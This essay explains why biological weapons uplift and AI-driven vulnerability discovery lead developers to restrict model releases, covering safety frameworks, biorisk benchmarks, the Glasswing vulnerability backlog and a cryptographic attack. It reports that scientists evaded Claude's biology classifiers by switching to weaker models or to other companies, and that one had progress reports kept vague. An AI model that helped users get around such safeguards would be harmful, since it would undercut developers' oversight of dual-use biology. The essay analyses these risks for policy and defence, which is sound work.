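# Biological weapons uplift and automated vulnerability discovery as reasons to block the release of AI models

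## What a release-blocking risk is

A release-blocking risk is a danger that an AI developer or a government treats as sufficient reason not to release a model until someone has reduced it. Most problems with AI models don't qualify. For example, a company can release a model that gives clumsy or mistaken answers and fix it later. A risk blocks a release when the people deciding think it would be too late to address the risk afterward. Two such dangers shaped the release of leading models in 2026. One is that a model could help people make biological weapons. The other is that it could find and exploit software flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

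The models concerned are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, build several of them. Their generality is part of the problem because dangerous abilities come with useful ones, such as drafting letters, debugging programs and explaining how proteins fold.

Whether a model's ability adds danger depends on what people could already do without the model. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they had before. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) compares the company's models with the internet, the most accessible alternative. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, however alarming the text looks.

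In software, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. Security researchers call it a zero-day until the people who could fix it learn of it. An exploit is working code or input that uses the flaw. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes skill and time, and many vulnerabilities never become exploits. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. In a Scientific American article written afterward, *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, said he expected turning vulnerabilities into exploits to get easier.

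Developers set out their rules for such cases in a safety framework, a published policy that specifies which safeguards each capability requires. Safeguards keep users from a model's dangerous abilities. They include training the model to refuse, checking who holds an account, and running classifiers, separate programs that detect risky requests or answers and block or reroute them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

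A developer reports a model's test results, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and gives the company's judgment on each threshold, along with the evidence for it. The company was writing about its own product and ran most of the tests itself.

### Forms of release

Developers can release an AI model in several ways. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the AI systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four situations matter most when a model has a dangerous ability.

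A developer can keep a model for internal use by its staff and systems. It can give access to selected partners, such as security teams or university laboratories. It can offer general access through a service, where anyone may send requests but the model stays on servers the developer controls. It can also publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Such a model is called an open-weight model.

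In the first three, the developer still holds the only authorised copy, so it can monitor how people use the model, tighten the safeguards, and cut off one customer or all of them. Researchers call this structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane. Anthropic used this control in June 2026, when it shut off Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to the model, according to *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model was back by 1 July with a new classifier.

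Nobody can do that once strangers have downloaded the weights. Each copy works without the developer's servers, and its owner can copy it again. Solaiman adds that downloading makes misuse hard to track and lets users weaken or disable the safety controls more easily. Fable 5's safeguards would not carry over to a downloaded copy, because a classifier running on Anthropic's servers has no effect on a model running elsewhere.

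Withdrawing a service stops future use, but people keep the answers they already have, including any exploits the model wrote for them. A closed model can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers in 2022, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

None of this makes open release a mistake in general. Outside researchers can study an open model far more thoroughly, and it is also dangerous for a few rich companies to hold all the capable systems, a concern Solaiman puts first among the considerations. Ordinary home computers can't run large models, which limits who can use the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that some developers of open models publish the weights but withhold the training data or code, and that the risks depend on which parts are released. Still, a developer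 who publishes weights can't correct a mistake later the way a developer who runs a service can.

### Why frameworks single out biology and software

Anthropic reviewed the safety frameworks that frontier developers had published by July 2025 and found that every one mentioned biological risk. The frameworks also cover other risks, such as AI that speeds up the building of better AI. General models could be used for fraud or propaganda too, but biology and cybersecurity keep coming up because of the size of the possible harm, who else wants the ability, and how many people a release reaches.

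The most obvious feature of a release-blocking risk is the size of the possible harm. A virus, unlike a bomb, can spread far beyond the people an attacker meant to hurt. Anthropic considers a biological attack a low-probability event with very high impact, and says that its own staff disagree about how large the risk is. Power grids, banks and hospitals run the same operating systems and software libraries, so a single flaw can expose many of them to attack at once.

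These abilities are also dual-use, meaning that they have legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. A company has to find the flaws in its software before it can repair them, and a scientist working on a vaccine asks some of the same questions as a person planning an attack. Restricting these abilities therefore hinders legitimate users too. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic found its first biology safeguards on Fable 5 too broad and cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026. The company continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which still restricts some legitimate researchers.

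The difference between a model and a dangerous expert is reach. A virologist with bad intentions can advise a handful of people, whereas anyone can get advice from a model on general release, at any hour and for a few dollars. If only one user in ten million would ever try to cause mass harm, a service with a hundred million users would have ten such users. Most would probably fail, with or without the model, but the developer cannot identify them in advance, and its release decision applies to every user.

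### Digital harm and physical harm

An attacker can carry out a software attack entirely by computer, and a model connected to the right tools can find a flaw, write the exploit and run it. Biological harm requires someone to obtain materials and equipment and do the physical work correctly, and a model can only advise that person. SecureBio bases its case on this difference.

The physical step gives some protection because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. But Anthropic argues that this barrier has been falling for reasons unrelated to AI, as laboratory supplies have become cheaper and more standardized. In a 2024 pilot with eight participants doing basic, harmless procedures, Anthropic found no sign that a model helped. However, the participants without the model did surprisingly well, which is not entirely reassuring. The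 pilot was too small to be conclusive either way.

Testers can also learn more about cyber risk than about biological risk. They can give a model a copy of a real program and see whether the exploit it writes works. This is only a partial check, because real targets have defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tried Claude Mythos Preview against systems with almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result in Scientific American to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent test in biology, so researchers have to use exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory tasks, and then argue about what the results imply. SecureBio therefore expects uplift to increase gradually, with no clear moment at which a model becomes biologically dangerous.

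A short delay in releasing a model is also more clearly useful against software attacks. If a software company learns of a flaw a few weeks before attackers do, it can write a patch and send it to every customer. It is much harder to say what a hospital would do with the same warning about a pathogen. The physical step makes a biological attack slower and less likely to succeed, but a successful one would be harder to undo. A developer that considered only one of these facts would worry about software alone or about biology alone.

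### From GPT-2 to December 2026

The practice of holding back a language model dates to February 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing.

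OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It also knew that other groups could build the same thing. It hoped to gain time for a discussion about publishing such models, like the discussions that biotechnology and cybersecurity had long had. In 2019 those two fields were only an analogy, but biological weapons uplift and automated vulnerability discovery have since become reasons to block a model's release.

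OpenAI then released the model in stages. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the larger ones with selected partners. By August two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, had replicated the full model. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done so, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI released the full weights nine months after the first announcement. It reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey it also reported, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest model's 6.72, so publishing the full model seemed to add little risk.

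People still draw opposite conclusions from this episode. The decision annoyed many researchers at the time, and GPT-2 did not cause the widespread abuse that was feared. But the absence of known misuse after a cautious release is weak evidence of what would have happened after an incautious one. I think a procedural criticism is more useful. OpenAI had no published threshold, so nobody outside the company could say which result would have justified withholding the model or releasing it.

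Safety frameworks were meant to address that gap. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, before its models came near the levels the framework described, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Of the two risks, biological weapons uplift was the first to lead to stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with added protections as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. In April 2026, the risk from automated vulnerability discovery kept Claude Mythos Preview from being released to the public. According to Scientific American, it was the first model since GPT-2 that a major developer had judged too dangerous for the public.

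As of December 2026, developers already restrict models because of vulnerability discovery. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the extra protections for that release. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

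Anthropic's lower threshold for biology, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached it. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns replacing the rare expertise behind novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed review of the system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it.

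## Why later models could raise biological risk

Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 covered only that model in one month. Very few people have ever had both the wish to kill on a large scale and the ability to do it with biology. The worry about later models is that they could give more people that ability.

### Motive and ability

Successful biological attacks are extremely rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have what a biological attack requires: scientific knowledge, practical skill, materials, and enough organisation to continue the work undetected.

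Models mostly affect access to knowledge. The internet holds a great deal of information about biology, but much of it is contradictory or wrong, and a web page can't answer questions from someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. Anthropic argues that a sufficiently good model could sort the reliable information from the unreliable and answer follow-up questions, which is closer to having an expert colleague.

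An example with invented numbers shows why that might matter. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a biological attack, one in 1,000 of them has the knowledge, and one in ten of those gets past every other barrier. The expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.1. If a model raises the share with the knowledge to one in 100, the expected number rises to 1, even with the other barriers unchanged. But if the chance of getting past those barriers is close to zero, the expected number stays close to zero however good the model is. The tenfold increase is also too high, because people who lacked the knowledge probably lack laboratory skill too, and would fail at later stages more often than a trained biologist. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the effect of AI with a more careful calculation of this kind, which uses six parameters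 and splits bioterrorism into stages. Its evidence comes from past cases, a forecasting survey and interviews with biology and biosecurity experts.

The argument about motive and ability also appears in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In passages quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei calls biology the area he worries about most and suggests that unskilled attackers might gain the most from AI. He also acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against the idea that motive and ability rarely occur in the same person. That evidence may be weak, because if attacks take skill, the attackers who get far enough to be studied will mostly be skilled, regardless of how skilled the others are.

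People outside Anthropic share this concern. Axios reported that AI leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta joined Amodei in a June 2026 open letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The letter and survey indicate how widespread the concern is, but they don't measure the risk.

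### Known weapons and novel ones

Later models could help novices make biological weapons that already exist, or help skilled teams make new ones. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds follow this division, and Anthropic treats the production of non-novel weapons as a separate threat model in its risk reporting.

Help for novices is dangerous because there are many of them. The harm from any one attack would be terrible, but roughly limited, because scientists have studied the known agents for decades and health agencies can prepare tests and treatments in advance.

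Skilled teams are far fewer than novices, but they already have training, laboratories and money, so most of the barriers that stop a novice don't stop them. The supply of rare expertise limits them instead. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers. If a model could replace the scarcest of them, a much smaller group could attempt work that once required a state. If a model became better than every human expert, the knowledge of the best living scientists would no longer limit what a team could do.

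This is why the danger from skilled teams could exceed anything seen so far. Doctors might have no test, vaccine or treatment ready for a novel agent, and nobody could use past outbreaks to estimate how far it would spread. The ability to design one would also be hard to detect in advance, because testers usually compare a model with human experts. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists understanding models that exceed all human experts among the field's most pressing problems. States have strong reasons not to deliberately release an agent they can't control, but it could still escape in a laboratory accident.

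### The Bio Capabilities Index

There is good evidence that models are getting better at biology. In June 2026 SecureBio opened a public dashboard of test results for nine companies' models over more than three years. Its Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several tests into one number. In some tests the model has to identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and in others it has to write code to operate laboratory machines.

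SecureBio borrowed the method from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a middling score on a hard test can count for more than a high score on an easy one. This makes it possible to compare models on one scale even if they were given different tests.

SecureBio reports that the index has clearly risen overall from one generation of models to the next, even with refusals counted against the models. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because developers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky tasks.

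The newest results are more mixed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers OpenAI's November model, which scored about 61% on a test of virology troubleshooting, compared with 21.6% for human experts. It scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test but did worse on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change. The scores exclude questions the model refused, so they reflect what it can do and overstate what the public can get from it.

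A higher score doesn't show how much more dangerous a person with the model has become, because the index has no natural unit of harm. A ten-point rise can't be converted into a number of extra people who could carry out an attack. A reader of SecureBio's essay on the "Bio Mythos" moment asked how an assessor could show that a better score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. Ho and Berg (2025) put a similar question to the AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, announced a long review whose main theme is the gap between scores and real-world risk.

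Ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images that older tests of AI models may miss. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* therefore introduces 100 tasks built on raw experimental data. Better tests of this kind would reflect laboratory work more closely, but they still wouldn't show whether a novice could do that work.

### Agents, design models and automated laboratories

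So far the model has given advice. An agent, a model that can use software tools and carry out a task over many steps, can do some of the work itself. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) note in *ABC-Bench* that agents can increasingly perform computational biology that once required experienced biologists. A user with a good agent may only need to describe the result they want, instead of having to understand a model's advice.

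Agents could also make more specialised tools easier to use. Biological design models learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and scientists use them to predict how molecules behave or to propose new ones. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 AI models in biology. According to Bettelheim and Owens, a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. They also cite researchers who complain that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

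Many of these tools have been hard to use without training in both biology and programming. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, finds that coding agents are lowering that barrier. Some developers try to limit misuse by withholding details of their tools, but this works only if nobody can rebuild them. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of this ability that AISI, a UK institute, built with SecureBio. When SecureBio ran the test on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, the model scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, and in some cases its rebuilt tools beat the published results. A developer that keeps a dangerous tool private may therefore gain less time than it expects.

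Automated laboratories would matter most, because they could reduce the practical skill a customer needs, which text cannot do. This is the least developed part of the argument. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, but the evaluation used harmless organisms and took place in simulation, where problems such as contaminated samples occur only if someone programs them in.

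### The sceptical case

Critics reply that the barrier is laboratory skill, not access to information. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that this skill comes from hands-on mentorship and that nobody acquires it by reading the entire internet. Living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them and often behave unpredictably, so a written procedure can be correct and still fail. States with money and trained staff have struggled to build biological weapons for this reason, and a lone attacker with a chatbot has far fewer resources. Much of the dispute depends on whether AI lowers the barrier of unwritten skill or only makes written knowledge easier to get, a question raised in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia.

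Critics also point to barriers other than skill. Raj Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, observes that AI has not yet removed the physical barriers, including the need for synthesised DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can screen those orders. And if hardly anyone wants to commit a biological attack, even a large improvement in ability may produce no attacks. These points are stronger together because an attacker has to get past every barrier.

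Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), with four other SecureBio scientists, give the fullest reply on skill in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They object to treating "tacit knowledge" as one thing. Routine techniques can take only days or weeks to learn, and about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, compete each year in a contest to engineer biological systems. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers can take years, and they concede that this kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices. They disagree with the critics about how much of it a dangerous project would need.

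A 2025 trial found no significant advantage for novices who used AI models in the laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes part of that result to wrong advice that newer models no longer give. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether later models could raise biological risk.

Screening orders is a good defence, but it has gaps. According to Panjabi, a bipartisan Senate bill on screening did not advance between January and October 2026. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends requiring sellers to screen every order above a minimum length, including private ones, and to verify their customers. Some researchers also worry that AI could help people get dangerous orders past the screening software.

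The shortage of motivated attackers is probably the most reassuring fact in the debate. But the record comes from a world in which few people had the necessary expertise, so we can't use it to predict how many would try if that expertise became common. The potential harm is so great that even a small number of attackers would be a serious risk.

Overall, the sceptical case is much stronger against the danger from novices than against the danger from skilled teams. A working laboratory has equipment, suppliers and people with practical skills, and it may have a legitimate reason for what it orders. Expertise may be the main thing such a team lacks.

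Panjabi proposes some observations that would strengthen the case that AI raises biological risk. One is evidence that a person without advanced training had used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required expert judgement. Another is proof that AI had substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. A model answering an alarming question would not count as either.

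### Five cases from September 2026

Until recently, almost all of this debate was about hypothetical users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five real cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries.

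The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a virus in ways that affected how it spread and escaped immune defences. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later began sending sensitive requests to other companies' models.

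In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how a bird virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest, and the company judged their help to be mainly clerical. In the third, a more capable model, Claude Opus 5, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, for research on how certain viruses disable immune defences. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two researchers used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, and one told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in official progress reports.

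The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is only partly right. Classifiers blocked the original request in the first case and pushed the second researcher onto weaker models, but they barely hindered the other three. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were professionals, some of them working on new compounds. The cases are therefore closer to the risk from skilled teams, and a filter that checks only the content of a request has trouble catching them. Anthropic concluded that it also needs to know who its users are.

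None of this shows that anyone meant harm, and Anthropic doesn't claim that anyone did. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying that nobody can determine from these cases what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. Armies study infectious diseases to protect their own troops. Researchers who evade a regional block may be hiding something, or they may want the tools that their American colleagues have. Anthropic is right that a researcher's sincerity proves little, since most Biopreparat scientists believed their work was basic or defensive research, but by that reasoning almost any research could be suspected.

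Others who read the report were more alarmed. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who saw it before publication, called the findings "chilling" in the New York Times. David Stiefel, in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, warned against both dismissing the cases and overreacting to them, but concluded that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That conclusion is too broad for biology, where the cases are clear evidence only that scientists will evade access controls to use Claude for dual-use research.

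The cases establish even less about ability. Anthropic could see what Claude contributed, but not how the same scientists would have done without it, so the cases don't measure uplift. The company also chose them as notable examples. When it examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. None of the five involved a Fable or Mythos model, so they can't show what a skilled team would gain from Anthropic's strongest models.

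## Why finding vulnerabilities could outpace fixing them

A software attack requires no laboratory work that would slow it down, so users depend on somebody repairing the flaw before an attacker exploits it. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but the people who check, repair and update software have not sped up nearly as much, and the number of known but unrepaired flaws is growing.

### From discovery to an installed repair

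Finding flaws used to be the slow part of securing software. Anthropic's May progress update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that several large companies that tried Claude Mythos Preview said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real by reproducing it, work out whether an attacker could reach it, and judge how much harm it could do. One example is curl, a free program for transferring data that billions of people use daily, mostly without knowing it, because it is built into other software. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Seven experienced maintainers, the people who look after the code, assessed each report. A report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually occupied more than one of them. They were getting three or four reports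 a week at the time. In late October 2026 they were getting about ten a day, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly notes for 24 October that he had spent most of that week sorting them.

The reports have also improved, which adds to the work. Maintainers could quickly dismiss the nonsense that early chatbots produced, but they have to fix the problem when a report is correct. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) dates the change to about March, when "AI slop" gave way to what he calls "high quality chaos".

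An outside researcher who confirms a flaw normally reports it to the maintainers in private. By convention, the researcher publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The secrecy helps only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, which becomes less likely as flaws get easier to find. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. If other researchers can find the same flaws independently, attackers probably can too.

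Fixing a vulnerability takes longer than writing the corrected code. A maintainer has to make the change without breaking other programs that rely on the code, then test and release the new version. Serious bugs that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. Many users also stay on older versions, so maintainers have to copy each fix into those, which is called backporting. Curl's October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, and Stenberg's weekly notes for 9 October 2026 describe backporting all the fixes to three older branches. Other projects miss some backports, which leaves users exposed to flaws whose fixes are already public. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a researcher who looks for security fixes that are in a project's main code but not in the version people use.

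Finally, users have to install the patch. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may want to test a patch before installing it on equipment that patients depend on. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many users have installed it.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers find 500 valid flaws a week and maintainers repair 100. The backlog would grow by 400 a week and reach 4,800 after 12 weeks. Clearing it would take another 48 weeks even if nobody found anything new. If the speed of discovery doubled and the speed of repair stayed the same, the 12-week backlog would be 10,800.

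AI can also help with repairs. If it raises them from 100 to 300 a week, the backlog after 12 weeks is 2,400. At 500 a week, repairs match new discoveries and no backlog forms. At 600, maintainers could clear an existing backlog of 4,800 in 48 weeks while keeping up with new discoveries.

But a model that only writes patches won't triple the rate of repair. Suppose a repair takes ten working days, two for writing the patch and eight for reviewing, testing and releasing it. A model that writes patches ten times faster cuts the total to 8.2 days. The same maintainers can then repair about 122 flaws a week, and the backlog after 12 weeks is still more than 4,500. Repair will speed up more only if AI also does much of the reviewing and testing, and maintainers trust the results enough to release the patches.

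The example treats all flaws as equally dangerous, but some are more serious than others. If only 50 of the 500 were serious and maintainers repaired those first, the serious ones would never wait long, however big the total became, though somebody would still have to identify them. The example also assumes an endless supply of flaws. Existing code has a finite number, so discovery should eventually slow, unless stronger models keep finding what weaker ones missed or programmers add new flaws as fast as others remove them.

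### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

The best real-world figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, but did not release it to the public. After a month, they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because companies keep flaws private until they have fixed them.

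More information is public about open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software and posts running totals on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026). Coopersmith (2026) copied the totals for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so readers can see how they changed.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
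|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws in May and 12% in November, but the number of unpatched reports tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those months, Anthropic's total reports grew by roughly 150 a week and total patches by about 23. Some of the unpatched reports will turn out to be wrong, since 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an independent check. The totals would have been higher if Anthropic had not stopped counting many duplicates in November, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

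Most findings stall before anyone confirms them. Anthropic pays six security firms to check them, and by November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings, about one in six. They judged 94.2% of those to be real. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that this rate shouldn't be applied to all the findings, because it covers only the reviewed ones. It also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic lacks the capacity to report all the confirmed flaws, so some of those are still waiting too.

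Claude also overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. Garrity found that, of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers can't repair the worst flaws in the backlog first if nearly every flaw is rated urgent.

The number of repairs is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, counts only 217 fixes. It reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in the two months to November while recording 15 more fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the subject, as does Anthropic. Cornelißen found that the 217 and the 629 come from different counts. The first covers entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, and the second covers every reported flaw that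 maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied. Garrity's September article gives the second count as 421, so it had risen by 208, not 15, by November. VulnCheck overstates how slow repair has been, but it is right that findings are growing much faster than fixes.

Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic asks people to trust figures whose details it won't release. Accounts from maintainers who received Mythos findings help here. Stenberg wrote in May about five findings in curl that were described as confirmed. After hours of checking, the maintainers accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity.

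In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports to open-source projects that sign up, without waiting for human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) presents the service as a response to the shortage of people to check findings. Curl signed up, and Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes the first email, which listed 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. Stenberg found that 41 of the 45 pointed to real problems, and 11 were still unaddressed when he wrote. VulnCheck noted that curl had decided 19 of the first 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. These figures are compatible because a bug can be real without being useful to an attacker. Stenberg thought the findings so minor that curl might reconsider taking part.

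His *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) has only praise for Aisle, a security company whose engineers spent about a year examining curl with AI tools. It credits them with 35 published vulnerabilities and with helping the project repair flaws faster than ever. Aisle's engineers checked their findings and wrote many code changes themselves. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project also checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These examples suggest that the size of the backlog depends a good deal on how much work the finder does before reporting a flaw. That work limits how many flaws the finder can report, which is the constraint Anthropic was trying to escape.

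### Flaws in cryptographic designs

The flaws described so far are mistakes in particular programs. In July 2026 Anthropic showed that a model could also find weaknesses in the mathematical designs that programs use to protect data. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard.

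HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher who was not a specialist in the field, took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs to find and verify the attack, which effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Each lost bit of strength halves the attacker's work. For a small test version, the estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, or by a factor of about 67 million.

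The designers withdrew HAWK the next morning, around 17 hours after the attack became public. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026) cautions against treating those 17 hours as the time the designers needed to evaluate the attack. Anthropic had shown it to them in June.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one's data at risk, and the full-size versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost strength, but Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that it would also have removed the efficiency that was the scheme's whole appeal. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks by people had come very close to the same result, and that a human reached similar results later the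 same week.

Green, a cryptographer, is more worried because the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It came from applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, and a company can pay to have a model do that again for other schemes.

A flaw in a deployed design would be much harder to repair than a flaw in a program. A programmer can fix a faulty program without changing anything else. If the design is weak, every program that correctly implements it is weak too, and everyone who uses it to communicate has to switch to a replacement. HAWK was easy to deal with because its designers only had to withdraw a proposal.

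Cryptography also has a shortage of people to confirm results. Anthropic could test the HAWK attack by running it, but a second attack, against a weakened version of a widely used cipher, would take far too long to run. The model found the second attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

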